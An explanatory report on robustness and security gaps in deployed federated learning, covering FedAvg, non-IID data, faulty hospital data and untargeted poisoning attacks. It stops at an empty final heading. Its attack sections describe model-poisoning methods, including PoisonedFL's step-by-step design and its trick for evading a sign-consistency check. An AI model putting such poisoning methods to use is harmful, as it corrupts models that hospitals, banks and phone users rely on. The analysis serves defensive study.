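# Robustness, security and interpretability gaps in deployed federated learning

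## How federated learning works and who takes part

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners, such as phone users, hospitals or banks, without requiring them to hand over the data. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes into a shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm. The researchers worked at Google and had phones in mind, because the photos and typed text on phones are useful for training but often too private to collect.

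Keeping each participant's data separate protects it but also makes training hard to supervise. A model update from a phone or hospital can be harmful because of malice, a fault or unusual data, and nobody can inspect the underlying data to find out which. Updates can also leak some of the data used to compute them. When the finished model makes a mistake, engineers cannot look up the training examples to find out why.

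### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its predictions. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are on the training examples. For each weight, the gradient measures how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Each training step moves every weight slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far.

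In federated averaging, or FedAvg, training goes in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a round into five steps:

1. The server picks a sample of clients (the devices or institutions that hold data) from those available at the moment.
2. These clients download the current global model, which is the shared one, and a program for training it.
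3. Each client trains the model on its own data, often for several passes.
4. The server collects the results and averages them. It may drop the stragglers once enough clients have answered.
5. The server changes the global model by that average, and the next round can start.

A client's update is the difference between its weights after local training and the weights it downloaded. Clients with more data count for more. If client k has nₖ examples and sends the update Δₖ, and n is the number of examples that all the clients in the round hold together, then the old global model wₜ becomes

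wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

McMahan and colleagues averaged the clients' full weights instead of the differences, which gives the same result because the shares nₖ / n add up to one.

Suppose two clinics want to predict how many days a patient will stay, using a model with a single weight, w, which is its prediction for every patient. Clinic A has 300 past patients, who stayed 12 days on average. Clinic B has 100, who stayed 4 days on average. The global model is currently w = 8. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient at each clinic is w minus that clinic's average stay, which is −4 at A and +4 at B. At a learning rate of 0.5, one step moves A's copy from 8 to 10 and B's from 8 to 6, so the updates are +2 and −2. The server weights each update by the clinic's share of the patients and computes 8 + 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 9. The average stay over all 400 patients is 10, and the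 next two rounds bring w closer to it, first to 9.5 and then to 9.75.

If each clinic instead takes two steps before it reports, A's copy goes to 11 and B's to 5, and the weighted average is 9.5 after one round instead of two. FedAvg saves time this way because phones compute quickly but upload slowly. McMahan and colleagues therefore gave each client more work between messages. In one of their settings, a client with 600 examples took 240 training steps before averaging. They needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than when clients sent a gradient after every step.

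The clinic example is easier than real cases because its loss has such a simple shape. With neural networks, there is no guarantee that averaging two good models produces another good one. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The averaged model was bad when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did clearly better on the full dataset than either network alone. FedAvg also uses a shared starting point, since it sends every client in a round the same global model, but the experiment is an observation about how such networks behave and not a proof.

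### Data that differ from client to client

In the digit experiment, both sets of images came at random from one pool. Statisticians call such data IID, for independent and identically distributed. Any one client's loss then equals, on average, the loss over all clients' data, so each client moves the model in roughly the right direction. McMahan and colleagues call every other case "non-IID", and there a client's own loss can be an arbitrarily poor approximation of the overall loss. The two clinics' data are non-IID. Clinic A's data move the model towards 12 days and clinic B's towards 4, and the compromise of 10 days suits neither clinic very well.

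Avent and colleagues sort the differences between clients' data by what varies. People's handwriting can slant differently even when they write the same words. Some labels turn up only in certain places, such as kangaroos in Australia and in zoos. Things with the same label can also look different, as parked cars do where it snows. Clients also hold very different amounts of data. The most difficult case is when the same input calls for different answers, as when two people would finish the same sentence with different words. No single model can be right for both, so some tailoring to each client may be unavoidable.

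Client selection skews the data further. Phones usually train at night, while charging and idle, so the examples come from different parts of the world at different times of day.

Researchers mostly study non-IID data by taking a standard dataset and splitting it among simulated clients by label, so that one client gets mainly cats and another mainly trucks. Avent and colleagues pointed out that real federations probably mix all these kinds of difference, and that nobody had characterised the mixture well. Simulation results depend on how the experimenter split the data, which matters for nearly every attack and defence researchers have tested.

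### Cross-device and cross-silo federations

Federations come in two main sizes. Cross-device federations join very many phones or other small devices, and cross-silo federations join a few institutions. The table gives typical figures from Avent and colleagues and from *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022), a study of attacks under realistic conditions.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
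|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Thousands to billions | 2 to about 100 |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | Usually all |
| Reliability | 5% or more drop out of each round | Almost always available |
| Identity | The server cannot address a particular client | The server knows each client by name |
| Usual bottleneck | Communication | Computation or communication |

Federated learning can sample phones unevenly, as it did for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese language model that Google trained over 38 days and 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones in each round. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point, meaning they were plugged in, on wi-fi and had enough battery. Of these, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least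 one task but never finished one. Phones were more likely to be selected if they were available often, or at hours when few other phones were.

Infrequent participation also makes it hard to keep a record of any phone's behaviour. Avent and colleagues assumed that a phone would typically take part only once in training a model. In a long training run for Gboard's English model, a single phone could return only up to eight times in 5,000 rounds. A phone that misbehaves once may never take part again, and even if it does, the server would not recognise it without client identifiers.

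Institutions are easier to hold to account. Contracts bind them, professional staff maintain their software, and they can take part in every round. But they may be business rivals, and one that contributes little can still receive the full model. Two institutions may also hold different data about the same people, as a bank and a shop in the same town do, which requires a training procedure other than FedAvg.

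### Where organisations use it

- **Phone keyboards:** Google trains the language models behind Gboard's auto-correction and next-word prediction this way, as Daly and colleagues report.
- **Speech recognition:** Apple's system has produced models for Siri's personalised speech recognition, according to the same paper, and Google lists federated learning settings on its help page for voice typing.
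- **Hospitals:** The Cancer AI Alliance is testing eight research projects on de-identified records from four US cancer centers, according to Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four. Dana-Farber, another member, puts the number of patients at over a million.
- **Banks:** Taiwan's Fubon Financial Holdings has a federated model for predicting fraud, which caught 80 percent of it according to a commentary, RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here's a Multilateral Alternative* (2026).
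- **Drug discovery:** Five pharmaceutical companies jointly refined OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, on more than 20,000 private structures, according to the operator's own page, Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*.

These projects are at different stages. Gboard's models serve the public every day, while the cancer projects are research. In banking, the payments network Swift ran a well-known trial with 13 banks, but Payment Expert's *Swift pilots AI fraud shield as banks look for united defence* (2025) reports that it used ten million synthetic transactions rather than customers' payments. The drug companies have finished a model that beat the strongest public model they tested by about 11 percentage points on structures held back from training, and four firms have begun a second project. Google has published far more technical detail about its system than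 the others, and much of what outsiders know about deployed federated learning is about Gboard.

Gboard has moved away from the textbook method. In the new system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones encrypt their training examples and upload them instead of computing updates. The training runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. Only programs listed in a public log can decrypt the examples. Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning because they define the term by the control clients keep over their data, not by where the computing happens.

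The new design conflicts with earlier thinking at Google. In 2019 Avent and colleagues called sending raw examples to such hardware "strongly dispreferred" to sending gradients, because a breach of the hardware would then expose much more. Daniel Ramage and Zachary Garrett co-authored both papers. The new design lets more phones take part in training and lets outsiders check the program, but it depends heavily on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this type has known weaknesses.

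### Who can misbehave, and what each can see

A client sees its own data and every global model it downloads, but does not directly see other clients' data or updates. It can influence the global model through the update it sends back. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways a client can manipulate that update. It can change its training data, change its local training settings, or skip training and send anything it likes. Gboard's new design removes some of these options, since a dishonest phone can still upload false examples but no longer computes the update. Security researchers also worry about "honest but curious" clients, which follow every rule but study what they receive.

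The server receives a message from every client in every round, and whoever controls it can read the global model, alter it or rig the averaging. In plain FedAvg they can also read each update separately, but secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, can restrict them to the sum. A single update can reveal quite a lot about a client's data. In the clinic example, a server operator who knows the learning rate can work back from A's update of +2 to an average stay of 12 days. Clinic B can also calculate A's update exactly if it knows how many patients A has, because it knows that the model went from 8 to 9 and that its own share of the change was −0.5. With thousands of clients in a round, this subtraction would give B only the sum of everyone else's contributions.

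Outsiders see the least during training, unless they can intercept messages. After training, what they can see depends on who gets the model. A phone model may go out to hundreds of millions of devices. Someone who fully controls one of those devices can read all the weights, while an ordinary user can only try inputs and see outputs. Institutions often keep the finished model among themselves, as the drug companies do. Avent and colleagues also treat the engineers who order the training as a separate party, because these engineers may see and compare models from many runs.

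These roles can overlap. An attacker may run many clients, real or invented, and a dishonest server may collude with some clients.

The server cannot see the training data in any of these arrangements. An honest clinic with short stays would send Clinic B's update of −2, but so could a clinic whose database had lost the records of its longer stays, or someone who wanted the predictions to come out too low. The server cannot check B's records to tell these cases apart.

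## Faulty clients and uneven data

Many failures in a federation involve no attacker. Suppose Clinic B starts recording stays in hours, so its average changes from 4 to 96. Starting from w = 8 with a learning rate of 0.5, B follows the training procedure correctly but now produces an update of +44, and the global model moves to 8 + 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 44 = 20.5 days. If training continues, the model settles at 33 days, which is far too long for patients at either clinic.

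Most faults are harder to notice than this one. If staff at a clinic enter some wrong diagnoses, or a thermometer is stuck at 37 °C, the clinic may train the model on false data while its updates stay an ordinary size. Two hospitals can prepare the same kind of scan differently, so that the same number means different things at each. A client that has missed a software release can cause the same mismatch. *Ten Quick Tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (2026), a guide that grew out of a US National Institutes of Health programme, warns that errors are especially hard to trace when sites run different versions of the code or change their data during training. A single missing value marked "not a number" can also spread through a client's calculations to its weights, which then makes the average "not a number" too.

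The guide calls systematic differences between sites' data "batch effects" and notes that they can damage a shared model much as deliberate poisoning does. Aggregation rules that restrict outlying updates can lessen this damage, whatever its cause, but may also reduce the influence of honest clients with unusual data.

### Client drift

Uneven data can do harm even when every record is correct. It causes client drift, in which each client's model moves during local training towards the weights that best fit its own data and away from those that would best fit all clients' data combined.

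Drift did no harm in the original clinic example because the loss had the same shape at both clinics and averaging cancelled the drift. With a small change to the example, the drift no longer cancels. Suppose the model predicts a patient's stay as w times a severity score, and each clinic has 100 patients. Clinic A's patients all score 1 and stay 12 days, so A's best weight is 12. Clinic B's patients all score 2 and stay 8 days, so B's best weight is 4. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is w − 12 at A and 4(w − 4) at B. B's gradient changes faster because its higher scores multiply every change in w.

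For all 200 patients together, the best weight is 5.6, where the two gradients are −6.4 and +6.4. Suppose the global model has already reached 5.6 and the learning rate is 0.1. What happens next depends on how long the clinics train before reporting:

1. After one step, A is at 6.24 and B at 4.96. The average is still 5.6, so the global model stays where it should.
2. After two steps, A is at 6.82 but B only at 4.58, because B's gradient has shrunk quickly. The average is now 5.70.
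3. If both clinics train until their losses stop falling, A reaches 12 and B reaches 4. The average is 8, and every later round ends at 8 again.

At w = 8, the model predicts 8 days for Clinic A's patients, who stay 12, and 16 days for Clinic B's patients, who stay 8. The errors are 4 and 8 days, compared with 6.4 and 3.2 days at the best shared weight. Drift has raised the mean squared error from 25.6 to 40 and shifted most of it to Clinic B. This drift comes from the extra local steps that FedAvg uses to reduce communication.

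Taking fewer local steps reduces drift but requires more communication. FedProx instead reduces drift by adding a penalty to each client's loss, proportional to the squared distance between its current weights and the ones it downloaded. If the penalty is twice that squared distance, the two clinics' shared model settles at about 6.3 instead of 8, even if both clinics train to convergence in every round. But no remedy for drift can resolve the conflict in the data. Even at 5.6, the model underestimates the stays of A's patients by more than half.

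Drift does not always reduce model quality much. In *Federated learning in medicine*, Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020) trained models across 10 institutions and reached 99% of the quality they got by pooling the data.

### Anomaly detection on medical devices

The damage was much larger in a study of connected devices by Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026), *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*. They trained a model to flag anomalies, such as attacks or malfunctions, in the devices' activity. They combined two public security datasets with a collection of medical-device logs and patient-monitor alerts to get 71,980 traces (summaries of activity), and tested on 22,698.

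The federation was a simulation with ten clients, two of which held only medical data. Its model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. All ten took part in each of 20 rounds of plain FedAvg. For comparison, Robalino-Díaz and colleagues trained the same kind of model on all the data in one place. Both models flagged a trace if they gave it at least a 0.5 probability of being an anomaly.

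| | Trained centrally | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of anomalies flagged), all devices | 0.993 | 0.530 |
| Recall, medical devices | 0.995 | 0.290 |
| Recall, other devices | 0.992 | 0.917 |
| Missed anomalies | 101 | 7,246 |
| False alarms | 484 | 14 |
| AUC, all devices | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The federated model missed nearly half the anomalies, yet its AUC, a standard measure of detection quality, was as good as the central model's. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal trace, so it depends only on the order of the scores. If every anomaly scored 0.4 and every normal trace 0.1, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss every anomaly.

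Similarly, most medical anomalies scored below 0.5, although they still mostly ranked above the normal traces. The model's probabilities no longer matched how often anomalies occurred. On the medical devices, the average gap between the two, called the expected calibration error, rose from 0.014 under central training to 0.657 under federated training. The AUC of 0.995 also covers all the devices together, and on medical devices alone the federated model's AUC was 0.940.

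Robalino-Díaz and colleagues then tried Platt scaling, which converts the scores into better-calibrated probabilities without changing their order. Recall on medical devices rose to 0.990, but a model that flagged every trace would have had a recall of 1. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on anomalies and on normal traces, fell from 0.645 to 0.607. The recalibrated model must therefore have raised false alarms on almost four in five of the normal traces, which made up 5% of the medical test set. The AUC was 0.940, so some other threshold must give a balanced accuracy of at least 0.82, but finding it takes labelled data from the medical clients. Laridi, Palmer and Tam (2024), in *Enhanced Federated Anomaly Detection Through Autoencoders Using Summary Statistics-Based Thresholding*, proposed calculating a threshold from summary statistics of the clients' data.

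The central model is a weaker baseline than its recall suggests, because its reported scores imply that it, too, flagged more than four-fifths of the normal medical traces. Some inputs also measured the proportion of anomalous events in a trace, which nearly reveals the label and may have inflated both models' AUC.

The drop to 0.530 also depends on when training stopped. In the first four rounds, the federated model's overall recall was about 0.99. It then swung widely, and recall on medical devices fell as low as 0.003 in round 19 before ending at 0.290 in round 20. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues attribute the swings to conflicting updates from clients with very different shares of anomalies. They expect FedProx to reduce the swings but did not test it. Their two tables give different figures for how much data each client held, but in both the medical clients had over 40% of the traces, so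 they were not a small minority outweighed by the others.

### Faults in hospital projects

Simulations like this one start from data that researchers have already cleaned and can inspect. Hospital projects often lack such data. Documented cases from hospitals are scarce. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *From Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities*, reviewed 107 healthcare studies and found that only 10 reported real deployments and only 12 described how they had standardised their data.

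RACOON is a network of all 38 German university hospitals. In *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024) connected six of them to train a model that outlines three kinds of abnormality in lung scans. Radiology staff at three hospitals drew the training outlines by hand, while staff at the other three corrected outlines drawn by an existing model. The instructions had not been specific enough to prevent this mismatch, which made the shared model worse.

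The team spotted the difference by counting the separate pieces in each outline, and found more at the hospitals that had started from automatic outlines. The checks missed other inconsistencies. In the study's preprint, Bujotzek and colleagues write that they could not look at the data themselves, so they found some of these only because the model did notably worse at particular hospitals. Their guide to such projects lists this problem as "malicious data", although the paper describes no attack and the remedy is to search by hand for invalid samples.

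Adding more hospitals to the training did not always improve the results. The best models combined the federated model's predictions with those of each hospital's own model. On the Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, these combined models averaged 0.47 for the three hospitals with hand-drawn outlines and 0.41 for the other three. Training across all six gave 0.44, and neither group improved on every measure. Federated training still beat the models that hospitals had trained alone, and it helped most where the hospitals' own models were weak.

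A much larger project had a similar problem with labels. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. They monitored the global model's validation score (its performance on cases held back from training), which exposed the labelling errors that lowered it a lot. They found subtler errors only after training, by looking for sites where the model scored unusually low. One of these, Site 48, had outlined tumours wrongly.

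Pati and colleagues concluded that federated learning is robust to such errors, because the average score across all sites showed no visible harm. That is encouraging for one bad site among 71, but they did not report retraining the model without Site 48 to measure the difference. The low score at Site 48 is also ambiguous. The site's held-out cases probably had wrong outlines too, in which case a correct prediction would have counted as a mistake. A site with correct labels and unusual patients could also score low, so someone has to look at the scans to find the cause.

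### Clients that drop out or finish late

Missing clients can also bias the model. In the original clinic example, the global model settles at 10 days. Suppose Clinic B's connection fails in half the rounds. In those rounds the server receives only A's update, which pulls the model towards 12 days. The model then hovers around 11 days, as if B had an eighth of the patients instead of a quarter.

With thousands of clients, random failures largely even out, but failures bias the model when clients drop out for reasons related to their data. Owners of old phones may write differently from owners of new ones, and a hospital with a poor connection may be rural and treat older patients. A server that closes each round once enough clients have responded adds to this bias by favouring fast clients. In Google's Japanese keyboard project, the millions of phones that never finished a task had no influence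 on the model.

A server that knows how often each client fails can compensate. In the example, it could double the weight of B's update whenever that update arrives and leave A's share at three-quarters, which brings the long-run average back to 10 days but makes the model fluctuate more. This correction is difficult with phones that the server cannot recognise from one round to the next, and impossible for clients that never finish.

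Waiting for every client avoids the bias but wastes time. In the German network, machines at the faster hospitals stood idle while the slower ones caught up, and lost connections forced the team to restart experiments. The causes were often mundane, such as nightly backups and mismatched graphics drivers. The team saved copies of the model during training so that a failed run could resume. In 15 of the 107 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, the server accepted updates whenever they arrived. Clients then don't have to wait for each other, but fast ones can contribute more often, and a slow client's update may be based on a model the server has since replaced.

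There is little evidence on how much this bias matters in practice. None of the 107 studies addressed differences in clients' hardware and connections. Bujotzek and colleagues described the dropouts in detail but did not measure whether the model performed worse for the hospitals that dropped out.

### Checks a site can run before training

A site can catch many of these faults itself, since its own staff can see the data:

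- Compare every file with a written specification that covers units, image dimensions and orientation, and the number of label types. The German hospitals used automatic validators for this.
- Match identifiers to confirm that each annotation belongs to the right scan.
- Compare summary figures with other sites, such as typical values, missing entries and the share of each label. This would catch a clinic that records stays in hours. For outlines, the number of separate pieces is worth including.
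- Record the versions of the code and data, and freeze both until training ends.
- Run the whole process on a harmless example dataset with planted faults, such as values missing at only one site. *Ten Quick Tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* recommends this before any real data are involved.
- Ask a specialist to review a sample of the labels, including those in the validation set.

Automatic checks work best on formatting errors. A tumour outline can have the right file type, dimensions and identifier and still be in the wrong place, so the specialist's review matters. A site can also run the current global model on its own data before contributing. Staff can then check the records with very low scores first, although a low score does not prove that the data are faulty.

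## Attacks that lower the shared model's accuracy

An attacker could deliberately ruin the shared model, as the clinic that recorded stays in hours did by accident. In untargeted poisoning, an attacker corrupts training so that the global model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs in general. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this availability poisoning, because the aim is to make the model too inaccurate to use. Poisoning attacks predate federated learning. The first known one, in 2006, was on software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

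Researchers call any client that may send anything at all, through malice or fault, a Byzantine client.

Attackers can poison the data or the model. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data, and the client's software then trains on it as usual. A common method is label flipping. For example, if the task is to recognise the digits 0 to 9, the attacker relabels every 0 as a 9, every 1 as an 8, and so on. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the client's model update directly.

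Model poisoning is more powerful than data poisoning because it allows updates that no data could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no false training example can make it 50, but a model poisoner can write 50 into the update. To do this, the attacker must control the software that computes the update, while a data poisoner only has to feed that software false examples.

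### Why a plain average fails

Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data train a model with a single weight. Nine are honest and send the updates 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.4, which average 1.0. The tenth sends −19. The ten updates add up to 9 − 19 = −10, so their average is −1, and the model moves the right distance in the wrong direction.

If nine honest clients send updates that sum to 9, an attacker controlling a tenth client can make the average equal any value t by sending 10t − 9. This requires knowing the sum of the honest updates, but an attacker who only wants to wreck the model can send any huge number.

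A server can catch an update of −19 by looking for outliers, so attackers have an incentive to stay within the range of honest updates. Suppose three attackers join the nine honest clients and each sends 0.6. The average drops from 1.0 to 0.9. None of the three updates looks suspicious on its own, because an honest client also sent 0.6.

Malicious updates are easier to disguise in real models, which have thousands or millions of weights. In the A Little Is Enough attack, malicious clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates at each weight. They all send the mean plus a fixed fraction of the standard deviation, such as 0.74. A typical honest update is about one standard deviation from the mean, above it at some weights and below it at others. Across the whole model, the malicious update is therefore closer to the mean than a typical honest one, so a filter that removes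 the most distant updates will remove honest clients first. The malicious updates still shift the average because they all deviate in the same direction, while the honest deviations largely cancel out.

Malicious updates are even easier to hide when clients' data are non-IID, because honest clients' updates then differ more from one another. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that several older attacks were less effective against defences when clients' data were similar.

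Staying hidden also limits the damage an attack can do. Xie and colleagues tested the A Little Is Enough attack with one malicious client for every five honest ones, and let the attackers see all the honest updates. Under plain averaging, the error rate on handwritten digits rose only from 2.11% to 2.28%.

### How many clients an attacker could control

Many studies of poisoning have assumed that attackers control 20 to 50% of a federation with 50 to 100 clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that this is unrealistic for large deployments. They classified untargeted attackers by whether they can alter updates or only data, whether they can see the global model ("whitebox") or not ("nobox"), and whether they adapt during training ("online") or prepare everything beforehand ("offline"). Of the eight combinations, they consider two realistic:

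- Nobox offline data poisoning: The attacker corrupts the data on some clients once, before training, and never sees the model. It might reach up to 0.1% of clients.
- Whitebox online model poisoning: The attacker has broken into some clients, reads the global model whenever the server picks one of them, and crafts a new update each time. It might reach up to 0.01% of clients.

They rule out the other six because an attacker who has broken into a device can see the model and would use that access for the strongest attack available, while a data poisoner who cannot see the model cannot adapt the attack to it.

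The two percentages are estimates based on earlier surveys and discussions among experts, and they reflect how much an attack would cost. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of its clients would mean controlling 250 million phones. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and disable their protections, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or exploit a popular app to build one. The attacker would then have to evade Android's malware and abuse checks, and perhaps pay engineers to keep up with changes to the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a team with this much access could instead steal passwords or commit bank fraud. An insider who could reach more than 10% of clients could probably control the server too.

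This argument is strong against 25% but weaker for a ceiling of 0.01%. On a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. Many models draw on far fewer phones. In a project the size of Google's Japanese keyboard model, 0.01% of the available phones is 3,550, which would cost less than $90,000. An attacker could also get their phones picked more often by keeping them plugged in and online all day.

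The cost argument also depends on attackers wanting to make money directly. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves suggest that a company could instead gain from making a competitor's service slightly worse.

### How much accuracy the attacks cost

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested both kinds of attack in simulations. In the largest, they split FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, among 34,000 clients, and the server picked 50 clients in each of 500 rounds. They also used CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, with 1,000 clients, and Purchase, a set of shopping records, with 5,000.

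The simulated data poisoners trained on many examples with flipped labels. The model poisoners trained to raise the loss instead of lowering it, then multiplied the resulting update by a very large number. The table gives the global model's accuracy under plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% of clients poison the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
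| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They concluded from these results that even plain averaging is "highly robust" when the share of attackers is realistic. This fairly describes the data-poisoning results. The attackers had an unrealistically large advantage, since each FEMNIST poisoner had 20,000 false examples while an honest client had about 20 real ones. When the researchers limited poisoners to 100 times the average amount of data, the accuracy losses on FEMNIST and CIFAR10 were negligible.

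"Highly robust" is much harder to justify for model poisoning. On FEMNIST, attackers controlling 0.01% of the 34,000 clients, only three or four, raised the share of characters the model got wrong from 16.6% to 26.6%, which is 60% more mistakes. Shejwalkar and colleagues call a drop in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a deployed system, and the 10-point drop on FEMNIST is larger. Accuracy fell by less than one point when the server limited the length of each update, so "highly robust" describes a system with that simple defence better than one without it.

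The ten-point figure is uncertain. In their detailed results, Shejwalkar and colleagues report FEMNIST losses of about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning, which reverses the order of the two attacks.

Their accuracy figures may also understate the damage, because they record the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. A model that reached 73% and then collapsed would still count as 73%. Such a collapse is likely under plain averaging, because the researchers found that a single model poisoner stops all learning as soon as the server picks it. With three attackers among 34,000 clients, the server has about an 89% chance of picking at least one within 500 rounds. The reported accuracy may therefore mostly reflect how far training got before the first attacker took part.

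### How often the server picks an attacker

Random selection is plain averaging's main protection in these simulations. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients in each round and one of the 100 is malicious, the attacker has a 10% chance of taking part in any given round and a 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, chance of taking part in five given rounds in a row.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this calculation to criticise attacks that depend on taking part at particular times. Other attacks need several malicious clients in the same round. They calculate that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round of ten. The exact number is 69 if the server cannot pick the same client twice in a round. An attacker with ten clients would get four or more of them into fewer than 1% of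 rounds.

But an attacker who needs only one client in one round can wait to be selected. The single attacker among 100 clients has an 88% chance of taking part at least once in 20 rounds (1 − 0.9²⁰). With ten attackers, 67% of rounds include at least one.

Rounds with more clients help this kind of attacker. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 at random, as in the FEMNIST simulation, about 0.5% of rounds include an attacker. If it picks 6,500, as Google did for its Japanese keyboard model, 48% do. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that picking more clients per round made model poisoning more damaging under plain averaging, so the small accuracy losses they measured probably would not hold in an undefended system with rounds as large as Google's.

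### Fake clients

An attacker may not need real phones. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) proposes an attack in which every malicious client is fake. For example, the attacker could run software on a laptop that imitates many Android phones and registers each one with the server. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) describes a range of attackers, of which those using fake clients have the lowest costs and the least information.

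Fake clients have no real data and no access to other clients' updates, but the server sends them the global model. In MPAF, the attacker picks a model with random weights, w′, which performs no better than guessing. If the current global model is w, each fake client sends λ(w′ − w), where λ is a large number such as a million. This pulls the global model towards w′.

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a deployed system already blocks fake accounts, so they exclude this kind of attack. They argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should improve its device checks before it uses federated learning. That is sensible advice, but their ceilings of 0.1% and 0.01% hold only where those checks work.

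### Attacks that push the same way in every round

Even with many fake clients, the older attacks did limited damage to models protected by defences. Xie and colleagues traced this to the attackers' updates counteracting those from earlier rounds. Late in training, MPAF's updates reversed direction on more than 35% of the weights from one round to the next, and those of another older attack did so on more than 40%.

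In the clinic example, an attacker shifts the model further by pushing in the same direction every round. Honest updates close half the gap to 10 days each round. If the attacker also pushes the model down by one day each round, it settles at 8 days. If the attacker alternates between pushing down and up by one day, the model stays within 0.7 days of 10.

Xie and colleagues designed an attack, PoisonedFL, that keeps its direction, and Xie and colleagues presented it at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2025. It works as follows:

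1. Before the attack, the attacker randomly chooses "up" or "down" for each weight. All the fake clients keep to these choices throughout.
2. In each round, the attacker takes the last change in the global model and subtracts an estimate of the fake clients' contribution. What remains indicates how much honest clients are changing each weight, and the fake updates copy these relative sizes.
3. The attacker scales the fake updates in proportion to the length of the last change in the global model.
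4. It then checks whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the past 50 rounds by more than chance would explain. If not, the server is probably filtering out the fake updates, so the attacker makes them smaller.

Xie and colleagues tested the PoisonedFL attack against plain averaging and eight defences on five datasets. Their main experiments had 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, and the server picked 10% of all clients in each round. PoisonedFL raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations of method and dataset the model ended up close to random guessing or worse. With trimmed mean, a defence that drops the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging, PoisonedFL raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 2% to 89%, while the MPAF attack raised it only to 11%.

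Updates that always point in the same direction could reveal the fake clients, so Xie and colleagues also tested a server that checked for clients whose updates kept the same signs from round to round. The attack evaded this check once each fake client randomly flipped about 8% of its signs.

These results are compatible with those of Shejwalkar and colleagues because the shares of attackers are very different. The 240 fake clients made up 17% of the federation. The smallest number Xie and colleagues tried was 1% of the number of honest clients, which is still roughly 100 times the 0.01% ceiling. On CIFAR10, 5% was enough to beat all but two of the defences. PoisonedFL also relies on seeing recent global models, which an attacker with very few clients would often miss.

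Shejwalkar and colleagues tested slow poisoning over 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients malicious. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points when the server limited the length of updates, and not at all under two more complex defences. But those attacks were not designed to keep the malicious updates pointing in the same direction across rounds. Neither team tested an attack like PoisonedFL at 0.1% or below. How dangerous such an attack is in practice depends largely on how many fake clients an attacker can register, which simulations of training cannot measure.

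### Federations with few members

Random selection offers no protection in a federation of hospitals or banks, where every member usually takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider model poisoning impractical there, because an outsider would have to stay inside an institution's systems for much of the training, and a dishonest member would be breaking a contract. Xie and colleagues agree that verified institutions are harder to compromise or fake. These arguments are plausible, but neither team tested them.

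Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning by the institutions' own users, such as a bank's customers. It had almost no effect, whether the malicious users were spread across all the institutions or concentrated in a few. However, they assumed every institution had the same number of users.

FedAvg gives more power to a member with much more data than the others. In the earlier example, one of ten equal clients had to send −19 to turn an average of 1.0 into −1. A member with 60% of the data would need to send only about −2.3, since 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2.33 is about −1. That update is much less conspicuous, and the federation would lose most of its data if it excluded the member.

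A member can also lie about its size if the server relies on the number it reports. Suppose Clinic B claims 2,700 patients instead of 100. Its share rises from 25% to 90%, and the model settles at 4.8 days instead of 10. B still computes every update honestly, so checking only the updates would not reveal the lie.

### Evidence of attacks on deployed systems

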